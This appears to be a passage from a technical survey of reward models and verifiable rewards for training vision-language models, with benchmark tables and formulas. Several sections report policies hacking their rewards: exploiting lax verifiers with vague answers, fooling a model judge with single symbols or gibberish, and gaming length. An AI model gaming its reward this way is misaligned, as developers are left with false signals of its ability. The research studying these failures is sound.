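One way to repair a reward model is to keep collecting human comparisons of the policy's latest responses. Sun and colleagues considered this too costly and doubted that it would make the reward model much better at judging images. Their alternative, Factually Augmented RLHF (Fact-RLHF), gives the reward model extra text along with the image, prompt and response, both when it is trained on human comparisons and when it scores the policy's responses. For photographs from COCO, a large collection of captioned images,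 the extra text is five human-written captions. For questions from A-OKVQA, a multiple-choice dataset, it is three written rationales for the correct answer.

If five people caption a photo of a parked motorcycle and none mentions a rider, a response about "the woman riding it" conflicts with the captions, and the reward model can detect this without analyzing that part of the image. However, the method requires images that people have already captioned, and it can miss false claims about details that no caption mentions.

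Fact-RLHF also adds rewards that come from simple rules. A correct answer to a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question earns 2 points and a wrong one earns 0, although the paper calls this a "correctness penalty". An incomplete response loses 8 points. The length term is

$$r_{\text{length}} = c\,\frac{|y|}{896}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response and 896 is the maximum. The coefficient $c$ is −10 for general questions and −40 for requests for a detailed description. For complex reasoning questions it is +2.5, which makes it a small bonus for length. A description of 100 tokens loses 4.5 points and one of 200 tokens loses 8.9, so the second hundred tokens have to raise the reward model's score by more than 4.4 points to be worth writing.

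The policy trained for about 500 PPO steps on 50,000 prompts from LLaVA's conversations, 12,000 multiple-choice questions and 10,000 yes-or-no questions. The table compares versions of the 7-billion-parameter policy. On LLaVA-Bench, GPT-4 rates answers relative to those of a text-only GPT-4. MMBench is a multiple-choice test of general ability.

| Training of the 7B policy | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | MMBench |
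|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 |
| RLHF, 7B reward model | 87.8 | 1.8 | 50.8 |
| RLHF, 13B reward model | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 |
| Fact-RLHF, 13B reward model | 94.1 | 2.1 | 51.4 |

Most of the improvement on LLaVA-Bench came from the larger reward model, which also received images at a higher resolution. The hallucination score did not improve with the larger model, and the MMBench score fell. Sun and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement in hallucination to the policy earning higher rewards from the plain reward model by giving longer responses.

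The last row of the ablation adds the captions and rationales, the correctness reward and the length penalty all at once, so any of them could account for the extra 0.3 points on MMHal-Bench. The length penalty is a plausible cause, since Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can score well on that benchmark.

The higher score did not come with fewer hallucinations either. In the detailed results, the share of answers containing a hallucination was 67% before reinforcement learning and 68% after for the 7B model, and 55% and 57% for the 13B model. The score could still rise because GPT-4's scale also gives points for informativeness. A very informative answer with a hallucination gets 2 points, while an uninformative one with a hallucination gets none. LLaVA-RLHF is therefore good evidence that a stronger reward model can produce answers GPT-4 prefers, but weak evidence that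 it makes a VLM more truthful.

A smaller experiment supports the idea that a reward model is most useful for judging a policy's own responses. Sun and colleagues used the Fact-RLHF reward model to discard between 30% and 70% of LLaVA's training examples, then fine-tuned LLaVA on the rest. The resulting models scored between 81.2 and 81.8 on LLaVA-Bench, compared with 81.0 for the original, and their scores on other benchmarks hardly changed. The researchers suggest that filtering failed because it never shows the model its own mistakes, though they also suspect that the reward model was too weak.

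### A scalar reward model in PPO

InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward is a scalar reward model, which outputs a single number and no explanation. Zang and colleagues trained it on public preference datasets and new pairs covering documents, mathematics and video. For each new prompt, they took the answer from an existing training set and had their own VLM write alternatives. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, picked out alternatives worse than the existing answer. For mathematics and instruction following, programs compared the responses with known solutions.

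A reward model trained on pairs of this kind may learn to recognise who wrote a response. In an extreme case, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained a small reward model to prefer human captions to a VLM's captions of the same images. It ranked only 36% of benchmark pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing, and it favoured captions with more hallucinations when choosing among a policy's captions. Zang and colleagues used much more varied data, and their reward model did far better.

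They also removed pairs in which the preferred response was much longer than the rejected one, so that the reward model would not learn to reward length itself. They then trained their VLM with PPO, mostly on chat and instruction-following prompts. All four benchmarks in the table use a model such as GPT-4o to grade open-ended answers.

| Benchmark | Before PPO | After PPO | After PPO, no length filter |
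|---|---|---|---|
| WildVision | 37.5 | 74.6 | 76.2 |
| MIA-Bench | 80.4 | 84.0 | 87.0 |
| MM-MT-Bench | 3.85 | 5.70 | 5.86 |
| MM-Vet v2 | 45.8 | 54.8 | 56.6 |

These are large gains, and scores for general knowledge and mathematics stayed about the same or rose slightly. The clearest loss was on questions about charts, where the score fell from 82.2 to 80.5. PPO with a learned reward can evidently work on a VLM. The comparison is only with the supervised model, so it doesn't show whether DPO would have done as well with the same data.

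The last column makes the gains harder to interpret. Without the length filter, the average WildVision response grew from 274 to 361 tokens and every score went up. Zang and colleagues attribute this to graders scoring long answers higher, and kept the filter because they thought users would prefer shorter ones. GPT-4o also labelled part of the reward model's training data, and a model of the same kind graded the results, so some of the improvement may reflect the grader's preferences.

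The reward model was also useful after training. In best-of-N selection, a policy generates N responses and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. With four responses per prompt, the WildVision score rose from 74.6 to 77.7, while average length increased by only nine tokens. This is better evidence that the reward model measures quality, because length explains very little of the gain.

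### What the benchmarks measure

Comparing reward models by training a policy with each one takes a lot of compute, so developers usually test them on preference pairs with known labels. A reward model's accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the response labeled as better.

VL-RewardBench has about 1,250 pairs in three categories: general requests, hallucination and reasoning. Overall accuracy counts every pair equally, while macro accuracy averages the three categories. The two can differ when a model's results are uneven. InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward got 84.7% on general requests but about 63% on each of the other two categories. Its overall accuracy was 65.8%, the same as GPT-4o's, and its macro accuracy was 70.0%.

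Multimodal RewardBench has 5,000 pairs and covers correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and questions about images. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that experts labeled the pairs. Multimodal RewardBench's reasoning category includes coding, which VL-RewardBench does not report separately.

A reward model's score on the safety category can be misleading. Li and colleagues used the same recipe to train reward models from VLMs of different sizes. The 2-billion-parameter model scored 99.8% on safety, while the 8-billion-parameter model scored 18.7%. They traced the gap to response length, as one model favored long responses and the other disfavored them. The larger model did better on the remaining categories, but its overall score was five points lower.

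Both benchmarks test only whether a reward model ranks two responses correctly, and the responses usually come from models other than the policy in training. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the difference in reward, so two reward models with the same accuracy can change a policy by very different amounts. In the DPO example of the parked motorcycle, a reward lead of 0.2 made the odds of the better answer 7.4 times as high, while a lead of 0.01 would have raised them by only a tenth.

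### What a systematic comparison found

Most reward models differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to know why one is better. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) varied the parts one at a time. They first trained several types of reward model on the same set of about 200,000 preference pairs.

| Type of reward model | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
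| Scalar score | 75.6% | 64.5% |
| Written critique, then score | 62.8% | 63.9% |
| Immediate verdict, "1" or "2" | 73.1% | 69.3% |
| Written reasoning, then verdict | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| The same with reinforcement learning (R1-Reward) | 71.4% | 82.2% |

No type of reward model scores highest on both benchmarks. R1-Reward, which learns through reinforcement learning to reason before choosing, leads on Multimodal RewardBench, and much of that lead comes from coding and safety. The scalar model scored highest on VL-RewardBench. Zhang, Yang and colleagues chose to develop the scalar type because it is simple and fast enough to use during reinforcement learning, and they expected more safety and coding data to fix its weaknesses.

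Replacing the reward model's usual single scoring layer with two layers and a nonlinear function between them raised VL-RewardBench accuracy from 71.2% to 76.5%. Three layers gave 71.4%, four gave 69.1% and five gave 73.5%. This erratic pattern suggests that some of the differences are chance variation between training runs. Dividing the reward by the logarithm of the response's length, a common remedy for length bias, brought no improvement.

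The choice of data had clearer effects. Reward models trained on any of four text-only preference datasets scored between 68% and 71% on Multimodal RewardBench, about as well as those trained on MMPR's 2 million image-based pairs (69.8%) and better than those trained on RLAIF-V's pairs (65.3%). Zhang, Yang and colleagues credit the safety and mathematics content of the text datasets. But on VL-RewardBench's hallucination category, models trained on the text-only datasets scored 58% to 63%, compared with 92.4% for RLAIF-V and 95.5% for MMPR. A developer who looked only at Multimodal RewardBench could conclude that image-based preference pairs hardly matter.

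The final model, BaseReward, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.8 million pairs, about 2 million of them from MMPR. It scored 82.2% on VL-RewardBench and 72.8% on Multimodal RewardBench. Averaging its scores with those of a second reward model raised these figures to 84.4% and 73.6%.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues then used BaseReward to train the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO. The prompts had known answers, so they could compare BaseReward's score with a rule that gives 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. They also tested a hybrid that gives 1 for an exact match and otherwise maps BaseReward's score to a value between 0 and 1.

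| Reward used in training | WildVision (chat) | LLaVA-Wild (chat) | MMStar (general) | MathVista (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 48.4 | 82.3 | 54.7 | 61.8 |
| Exact match | 46.4 | 80.3 | 55.7 | 63.1 |
| R1-Reward | 51.4 | 82.7 | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| BaseReward | 54.0 | 84.0 | 56.3 | 60.9 |
| Exact match and BaseReward | 54.0 | 85.0 | 56.9 | 64.3 |

This is the most direct support for the claim that a learned score covers open-ended answers. Training on exact matches alone made the policy worse at conversation than it was before training, while training with BaseReward made it better. But BaseReward also slightly lowered the mathematics score, so it was a poor substitute for checking answers where that was possible. The hybrid did best on all four of these tests.

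### Critiques, criteria and separate dimensions

A scalar score does not explain a preference. If a response describes a scene vividly but miscounts the people in it, the score combines both, and a developer cannot tell which affected it more. Several projects have tried to make the reward model analyze a response in more detail before scoring it.

According to Li and colleagues, the MM-RLHF project collected 120,000 human comparisons. Its reward model first writes a critique of a response, and a scoring layer then turns the critique into a number, so the score can be no better than the critique. The original model learned from critiques written by people, which are hard to collect in large numbers. It ranked 82% of pairs correctly on the project's own benchmark and 67.1% on Multimodal RewardBench, but only 50.2% on VL-RewardBench, which is about chance. Zhang, Yang and colleagues rebuilt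 this type of model with critiques from GPT-4o, and it reached 62.8% on VL-RewardBench, so the original's weak result does not show that critiques are ineffective in general.

*Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced VL-MDR, which scores responses on separate dimensions without generating text. The researchers defined 21 dimensions, including object counting, object location, bias and geometry. They gathered 414,000 preference pairs from seven datasets and had three large VLMs name the three most relevant dimensions for each prompt and compare the responses on them. They kept the 321,000 pairs on which all three VLMs agreed with each other and with the original label.

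VL-MDR reads the image and prompt, selects three dimensions and gives each a weight. It then reads the response, produces a score $s_k$ for each dimension $k$, and combines them:

$$R(I,x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{21} \alpha_k\,\sigma(s_k), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{m_k\,e^{u_k}}{\sum_{j} m_j\,e^{u_j}}$$

Here $m_k$ is 1 for the three selected dimensions and 0 for the rest, and $u_k$ is the raw importance the model assigns to a dimension. Suppose the question is how many oranges are in a crate, and the weights are 0.6 for counting, 0.3 for location and 0.1 for object attributes. A response with the right count might score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, for a total of 0.81. A more vivid response with the wrong count might score 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, for a total of 0.48. The weights depend only on the image and the prompt, so a response cannot change which dimensions are selected.

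Chen and colleagues trained simplified versions of VL-MDR on 200,000 pairs to test which parts of the design helped. A version with a single score reached 64.6% on VL-RewardBench. A version with 21 scores but no labels for the individual dimensions reached 68.7%, and the complete design reached 70.8%. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from the more flexible scoring layers, and the dimension labels contributed less than the design might suggest. Trained on all of its data, VL-MDR reached 73.1%. Skywork-VL Reward, an ordinary scalar model, scored 73.0% in the same comparison, although VL-MDR was three points ahead on both Multimodal RewardBench and macro accuracy. BaseReward was not included in the comparison, but its 82.2% suggests that good data can matter more than separate dimensions.

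*Rationale Matters* (Qiu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that write down their criteria, assess two responses against them and then name the better one. Training normally rewards only the final verdict, so a model could reach its verdict first and then invent criteria to justify it. The paper's model, Proxy-GRM, earns an additional reward if a second, frozen VLM picks the right response when following the same criteria. This raised accuracy from 72.2% to 75.2% on VL-RewardBench, but only from 85.3% to 85.6% on Multimodal RewardBench.

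The criteria do carry information, since giving them to another reward model, UnifiedReward, raised its accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 66.1% to 69.9%. However, Proxy-GRM writes its criteria after reading both responses, so it could word them to reveal the verdict, and the additional reward would encourage that too.

### Scores in 2026

The table gives overall accuracy. All the models have 7 billion parameters except the one from Li and colleagues, which has 32 billion.

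| Reward model | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF-Reward (2025) | 50.2% | 67.1% |
| InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward (2025) | 65.8% | 66.6% |
| R1-Reward (2025) | 71.9% | 82.2% |
| Skywork-VL Reward (2025) | 73.0% | 65.7% |
| BaseReward (2025) | 82.2% | 72.8% |
| Proxy-GRM (March 2026) | 75.2% | 85.6% |
| VL-MDR (April 2026) | 73.1% | 69.0% |
| Li and colleagues' model (October 2026) | 72.4% | 73.3% |

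The 2026 models have not improved both scores at once. Qiu and colleagues describe Proxy-GRM as state of the art on both benchmarks, but they too leave out BaseReward, which had already scored seven points higher on VL-RewardBench.

The October model is unusual because it needed no human preference labels. Li and colleagues left a VLM unchanged and trained only a single layer of a few thousand parameters on top of its internal vectors. The preferred response in each pair was a caption from the web. The rejected one was usually the same caption with a detail altered, so that a red fence became blue, for example. They did use a labelled benchmark to decide which of the VLM's layers to read from. (Their Multimodal RewardBench figure leaves out part of the safety category, which the benchmark's creators have not released.)

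### Whether a higher score means a better policy

A reward model's benchmark accuracy is often a good guide to how well it chooses among finished responses. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which the VL-RewardBench accuracy of models that write out their judgements had a correlation above 0.9 with their success in best-of-N selection. *Agent-RewardBench* (2025), which tests how well reward models judge the perception, planning and safety of agents that work with images, reports a correlation of 0.98 between its scores and success in a guided search on website tasks. That figure comes from five reward models and 100 tasks.

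When Li and colleagues tested their own reward models on captions and questions, however, benchmark accuracy did not predict which model would help most across their selection tests. They trained two of the models on different halves of the altered captions, and both scored about 60% on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench. On VL-RewardBench's hallucination category, one scored 78.4% and the other 72.0%.

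They then trained another reward model on the policy's own responses, using an automatic check to label the mistakes. It scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, below the 66.9% and 68.2% of two models trained on altered captions. Yet only this model reduced hallucination in the captions it selected, by 5.1 percentage points compared with the policy's default captions. This is a narrow success, because the same check supplied the labels and measured the result, and it covers only certain objects. It still fits the original argument for reward models, that they should be good at judging what the policy writes.

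Selecting a response is easier than training on a score, because in training the policy can adapt to the reward model's mistakes. Chen and colleagues came closer to testing the effect on training. They used seven reward models to label preference pairs and trained the same VLM, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, on each set with DPO. The reward models' accuracy on VL-RewardBench ranged from 41% to 73%. On the chat benchmark LLaVA-Bench Wilder, the VLM scored 67.8 before DPO and between 71.6 and 77.9 after it, with the trained versions ranking in almost the same order as their reward models' accuracy.

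The much more accurate reward model produced only a slightly better policy, though. MM-RLHF-Reward, whose accuracy on VL-RewardBench was around chance, produced a policy that scored 76.2, while VL-MDR, 23 points more accurate, produced one that scored 77.9. On WildVision the same two policies scored 67.1 and 68.3, up from 54.9. Part of the improvement they shared may have little to do with the labels. When Li and colleagues ran one round of DPO on a policy's own captions, the hallucination rate fell from 44.6% to 39.0% with pairs chosen by their reward model and to 41.2% with random pairs. Chen and colleagues did not report a run with random labels, which would have shown how much the reward models contributed.

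In these DPO experiments the reward model labels the data once and then drops out. The GRPO runs by Zhang, Yang and colleagues kept it in use throughout, but they compared only two learned rewards. BaseReward trained the better policy on most tests, as its lead on VL-RewardBench would predict. On Multimodal RewardBench, however, R1-Reward is ahead by more than nine points, so that benchmark would have picked the wrong one. (The paper's text gives BaseReward the win on every test, but its own results put R1-Reward slightly ahead on MMBench and MathVista.)

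Research on text-only models suggests that a single ranking of reward models may not be enough. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which examined more than 100 reward models, found that benchmark accuracy strongly predicted best-of-N results. In RLHF, results also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family. If this also holds for VLMs, the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another, and developers would need to test candidates on responses from the policy they intend to train.

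## The case for checking answers instead of learning a reward

Many questions about images come with a known answer, such as the solution to a geometry problem or the words on each sign in a dataset of street signs. A short program, called a verifier, can compare the policy's response with that answer and return a score, called a verifiable reward. Training the policy on these rewards is usually known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

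RLVR needs no preference pairs or reward model. With GRPO it needs no critic either, so the policy can be the only network in training. A fixed rule also gives the policy less to exploit than a learned score. But a rule checks only part of the response, usually the final answer.

### Rules for numbers, text and boxes

The GLM-V Team (2025), in *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking*, describe two VLMs from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, and publish the scoring rule for each type of task. Three of the basic measures are

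$$r_{\text{number}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |a-a^*| \le \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad r_{\text{text}} = 1 - \frac{d(a,a^*)}{\max(|a|,|a^*|)} \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(B\cap B^*)}{\text{area}(B\cup B^*)}$$

In the first two, $a$ is the policy's answer and $a^*$ is the known one. A numeric answer gets the full reward if it is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the known answer. For text recognition, $d$ is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one text into the other. If a sign reads "EXIT 24B" and the policy answers "EXIT 248", one of the eight characters is wrong, so the reward is 0.875.

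The third measure, intersection over union (IoU), is the area shared by the policy's box around an object, $B$, and the correct box, $B^*$, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. Suppose both boxes are 40 pixels wide and 40 high, and the policy's box is 10 pixels too far to the right. They share 30 × 40 = 1,200 square pixels and together cover 1,600 + 1,600 − 1,200 = 2,000, so the IoU is 1,200 / 2,000 = 0.6. The GLM reward is the share of boxes whose IoU exceeds a threshold, so this box would count at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7.

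Answers about time can be checked the same way. *InternVideo3* (2026) describes a video model that has to find when an event happens and is rewarded based on the overlap between its predicted interval and the correct one.

A rule that checks answers correctly for one task may not work for another. For example, "43" and "43.0" are the same answer to a mathematics problem but different answers to a question about the text printed on a label.

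### The GLM reward system

GLM-4.1V-Thinking has 9 billion parameters and GLM-4.5V has 106 billion, of which 12 billion are active at a time. Both train on many kinds of task at once, and only some of the rewards are purely rule-based. The others use a model judge, a language model that checks whether the response means the same thing as the known answer.

| Task | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
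| Mathematics | Numeric match with a tolerance; exact match or model judge for other answers |
| Physics and chemistry | As for mathematics, but a model judge if the answer has units |
| Charts | Numeric match with a tolerance, except for years; exact match, then model judge, for text |
| Text recognition | Edit distance |
| Object location | Share of boxes above an IoU threshold |
| General and spatial questions | Exact match, then model judge |
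| Long documents, guessing where a photo was taken | Model judge |
| Video questions | Exact match or model judge |
| Operating a graphical interface | Correct action and box overlap; exact match or model judge for questions |
| Open-ended tasks | Learned reward model |

A verifier must find the final answer before checking it. The GLM-V Team tried using a language model to find it, but the model made too many mistakes once the questions became varied. Instead, they trained the policy to put its final answer between two special markers, and the verifier reads only that part. They also turned multiple-choice questions into fill-in-the-blank questions, because a lucky guess would otherwise earn the full reward.

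Reinforcement learning raised GLM-4.5V's benchmark results by up to 10.6%. In a separate test, the team trained the smaller model on either one of four areas (science problems, text and charts, object location, or interface tasks) or all four together. Training in one area usually helped in others. The model trained on all four scored higher than every single-area version in science, text and charts, and general questions about images, which had no training set of their own, but not in object location or interface tasks.

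Mixing tasks also means that a faulty verifier for one task can harm training on the others. In one experiment, the verifier for science and mathematics was carefully tuned, but the verifiers for miscellaneous questions about single images and about several images were not. On the single-image questions, the policy adjusted its outputs to earn more reward without becoming more accurate. On the multi-image questions, it found shortcuts that repeatedly earned undeserved reward. After step 150, the science reward stopped growing and scores fell sharply on the science-related benchmarks MMMU, MathVista and AI2D, even though the science verifier was sound.

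The GLM-V Team conclude that one weak verifier can make the whole training run collapse. Their training curves show that the failures occurred together, but their evidence doesn't include a matching run that repaired only the poor verifiers. The explanation is still plausible, since all the tasks update the same weights.

In another pilot run, the policy took more than 500 iterations to find a weakness in its verifier. It answered "a correct number between 0 and 10" when asked to count objects, and "a velocity very close to the speed of light" when asked for a speed in a relativity problem. Some model judges gave these answers high rewards, although an exact match would have rejected both.

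### Model judges during training

Developers use model judges because rules are too strict. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured this problem on text-only mathematics questions in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They used GPT-4o to label 8,000 responses, after confirming on a sample that it nearly always agreed with human annotators. More than 99% of the answers that the rules accepted were correct, but the rules rejected 14% of correct answers on average, for example because a response gave "3 hours" where the key had "180 minutes". The rules rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solved harder problems and wrote their answers in more varied ways.

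Huang and colleagues therefore combined the two. They used rules to check every answer and a small model judge to review only those the rules rejected. They then trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO with different verifiers.

| Verifier | Average on six mathematics benchmarks, best checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0 |
| Rules, then a general 1.5B model as judge | 57.3 |
| Rules, then the same model fine-tuned for judging | 55.6 |

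On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised the judge's recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. During training, however, the judge's rewards jumped after about 450 iterations, while GPT-4o's scores for the same policy did not. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish, which the judge marked as correct. The run eventually collapsed.

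The general model was also vulnerable, accepting 24% of the meaningless symbols that Huang and colleagues gave it as answers. They suspect that their policy was too weak to find this flaw. A judge that works in one training run could therefore fail with a stronger policy.

Judges that give a verdict without writing out their reasoning held up better. One of them, xVerify-3B, accepted about 1% or fewer of the fake answers in each main category of attack, and in a full training run its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. It had also done well on the fixed test, so a judge can be both accurate and robust, but there was no way to tell from the fixed test which of the accurate judges would fail.

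Some image tasks can be changed so that a rule replaces the judge. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained VLMs in *OmniVerifier-M1* to decide whether a picture matches a prompt and to identify any error. In one version, the model explained the error in words and a language model compared the explanation with a reference. In the other, the model drew a box around the error and the reward was its IoU with a reference box. With Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy was 67.0% with explanations and 67.1% with boxes, but each training step took 11.1 minutes with explanations and 8.7 with boxes. The paper also credits boxes with preventing reward hacking, but the two versions were about equally accurate, so the experiment mainly shows that boxes save time.

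### Correct answers without the image

Even a perfect check of the final answer doesn't test whether the policy used the image, because the rule only compares two pieces of text. If the wording of a geometry problem gives all the necessary lengths, the policy can solve it without the diagram and earn the full reward. It can also guess that a table has four legs because most tables do. GRPO makes successful responses more likely, regardless of how the policy arrived at them.

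In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of RLVR's benefit comes from images by removing them during training. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems, for 100 steps of GRPO. They kept the questions and rewards the same but changed what accompanied the questions in each condition. They trained three models per condition and tested all of them with the real diagrams.

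| Shown with each training question | Accuracy with real images | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.5% | |
| Real image | 41.3% | 100% |
| Text derived from the image | 34.6% | 72% |
| Nothing | 31.2% | 57% |
| Plain grey canvas | 30.0% | 52% |

More than half of the improvement needed no images in training. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on grey canvases produced 78% of the improvement (confidence interval 64% to 92%). The pattern was the same on questions where the original model already gave a readable answer, so the models had not simply learned to write answers in the right format.

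The models still needed the diagrams at test time. When Ye and colleagues removed them, no version improved by more than five percentage points. Training seems to have strengthened the models' reasoning, such as setting up the right equation, which they could combine with a visual ability they already had. So a benchmark can show that a model uses an image without showing that training improved its visual perception.

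Ye and colleagues tested for visual improvement directly, using pairs of pictures with the same question but different answers. A model had to answer both correctly, so one that ignored the picture would always fail. Some questions marked a point on a chart and asked for its value, while others named a point and left the model to find it. After training on Geometry3K, the 3B model improved by 14 percentage points on questions with marked points, whether it trained with real images or grey canvases. On questions with named points, training with real images improved it by 1.8 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

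Longer training made this worse. In two runs of 400 steps with real images and a trainable vision encoder, accuracy on Geometry3K rose to about 44% and 45%, but accuracy at finding named points fell from 45.5% before training to about 41%. A developer who watched only the reward or the benchmark would have missed the drop.

### Questions that require looking

Developers can change the questions without changing the reward. Ye and colleagues generated plots with labelled points and asked questions such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" The lowest point might be at (−1, −1) in one plot and at (6, −1) in the plot paired with it. The wording gives no clue to the answer, so guessing almost never earns a reward.

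They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,880 such questions with ordinary GRPO, giving half the reward for correctness and half for format. The training plots had 8 or 12 points. On new plots with 20 points, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74% after 30 steps and 87.5% after 100. This time, training on grey canvases brought almost no improvement. Across four pairs of runs, the models trained on real images ended 35 percentage points ahead of those trained on grey canvases.

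Another version of the experiment kept the images but added captions that contained the answers. The policy earned nearly the same reward as before, but its accuracy without captions improved by only 12 points, compared with 32 for the policy trained on images alone. The policy learned less from the images when it could get the answers from the captions.

Training only on plots lowered the model's score on ordinary image questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. When plots made up a third of the training data, the model scored 51.9% on those questions and kept more than 80% of the gain in finding points. All of this evidence on constructed questions comes from coordinate plots, where it is easy to guarantee that a question can't be answered without the image.

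*HopChain* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to natural images at a much larger scale. Each question is a chain in which the model must find one object to know which to look at next, and the final answer is a number. A VLM writes the questions, and several people solve each one independently. The researchers keep a question only if everyone reaches the same answer.

Adding these questions to the usual RLVR data improved scores on 20 of 24 benchmarks for each of two Qwen3.5 models, the larger of which has 397 billion parameters. The smaller model did better when trained on longer chains, averaging 70.4 on five benchmarks with full chains, 66.7 with half-length chains and 64.3 with single steps. Wang, Liu and colleagues did not train a version on the same questions without images, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from better perception and how much from practice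 at long reasoning.

Filtering existing data takes less work than writing new questions. To prepare the data that teaches Qwen3-VL to reason before reinforcement learning, its developers discarded every visual mathematics problem that a text-only model could solve (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*). The filter removes the obvious cases, but a question that one model fails without the image may still contain clues in its text that another model learns to use.

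### Penalising answers that ignore the video

A developer can also put a test of image use into the reward. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B on questions about videos and asked it each question twice, once with the frames in order and once with the frames shuffled. The reward was

$$r = 0.9\,a + 0.1\,f - \lambda h$$

where $a$ is 1 for a correct answer, $f$ is 1 for the right format, and $h$ is 1 if the answer is correct and stays the same after shuffling. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

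Xu used 640 questions from a different dataset, all about the order of events, to measure the share of answers that did not change under shuffling. Without a penalty, the share was 75–78% early in training. It rose quickly between about steps 16 and 24, then settled near 91%. A second run with a different random seed followed almost the same path.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Answers unchanged by shuffling | Correct answers | Correct and changed by shuffling |
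|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% | 4% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% | 14% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% | 17% |

The last column subtracts the correct answers that stayed the same from all correct answers. It suggests that the penalty made more correct answers depend on frame order. But total accuracy fell by 27 points, about twice the gain in that column. Xu argues that the penalty removed accuracy that the model had not really earned.

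The design of the reward suggests another explanation. With $\lambda = 1$, a correct answer that stays the same when the frames are shuffled earns 0, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. The reward therefore favors a wrong answer whenever the policy can't make a correct one depend on the frame order. Some questions may also be answerable from a single frame, and for those, an unchanged answer doesn't show that the model ignored the video. A penalty below 0.9 would at least ensure that correct answers earn more than wrong ones.

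The timing of the penalty also mattered. Xu added it with $\lambda = 1$ for 50 steps at different points in the unpenalised run. The share of unchanged answers fell to 60% when the penalty started before the rapid rise, but stayed between about 78% and 88% when it started afterwards. These results come from one model and one kind of penalty, and the change may occur at different steps elsewhere.

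### Rewards for the steps before the answer

The GLM-V Team acknowledge that their models sometimes reach correct answers through faulty reasoning, and that training can then reinforce the faulty steps. A process reward model addresses this by judging the steps as well as the answer. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (Min, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents one that checks only for false statements about the image.

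Their model, Perceval, is a VLM fine-tuned on error annotations from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reads the image, the question and the policy's response, and returns a list of the phrases that contradict the image. Training still uses the final answer to compute the GRPO advantage, but each token in a listed phrase gets a lower one:

$$\hat A'_{i,t} = \hat A_i - \alpha\, m_{i,t}\, |\hat A_i|$$

Here $\hat A_i$ is the ordinary advantage of response $i$, $m_{i,t}$ is 1 if token $t$ belongs to a false phrase and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. If a correct response has an advantage of 1.0 but includes the words "the truck is on the left" when the truck is on the right, those words get an advantage of 0.9. They still become more likely, but slightly less so than the rest of the response. In a response with an advantage of −1.0, they would get −1.1.

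For a 3-billion-parameter policy, this raised accuracy from 80.1% under plain GRPO to 83.3% on V*, a test of finding small objects in large photos. The test has 191 images, so the difference is about six questions. The MathVision score also rose, from 23.4% to 26.3%, although training did not use Perceval on mathematics problems. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, most benchmark scores rose by smaller amounts and the ChartQA score fell slightly. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.3 brought the smaller model's V* score below plain GRPO's, probably because the listed phrases also contain many harmless words.

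Perceval brings back a learned judge, and with it the risk of reward hacking. Min and colleagues argue that their policy did not exploit it, because the share of responses with listed errors fell at first and then levelled off instead of falling towards zero. This is weak evidence because the count comes from Perceval itself, so it would leave out any false statements the policy had learned to phrase in ways Perceval misses. An independent judge, like the one Huang and colleagues used, would be a better test.

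### What recent models leave to a learned reward

Open-ended tasks have no answer key, and no rule can decide which of two explanations of a chart is clearer. For video, the GLM-V Team train on finding the moment when an event occurs, which a rule can score, and treat captioning as too open-ended for strict checks. Relying on checks alone can also damage abilities the checks don't cover, as happened to conversation in the BaseReward experiments.

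Most recent developers therefore combine the two kinds of reward, but they do not agree on the optimiser.

| Model | Division of the work | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Seed1.5-VL (2025) | Checks and a learned reward mixed in each batch | Variant of PPO, with a critic |
| GLM-4.5V (2025) | Checks for most tasks, a learned reward for open-ended ones | GRPO |
| Qwen3-VL (2025) | Separate reasoning and general stages | SAPO |
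| STEP3-VL-10B (January 2026) | Checks first, then a learned reward | PPO, with a critic |
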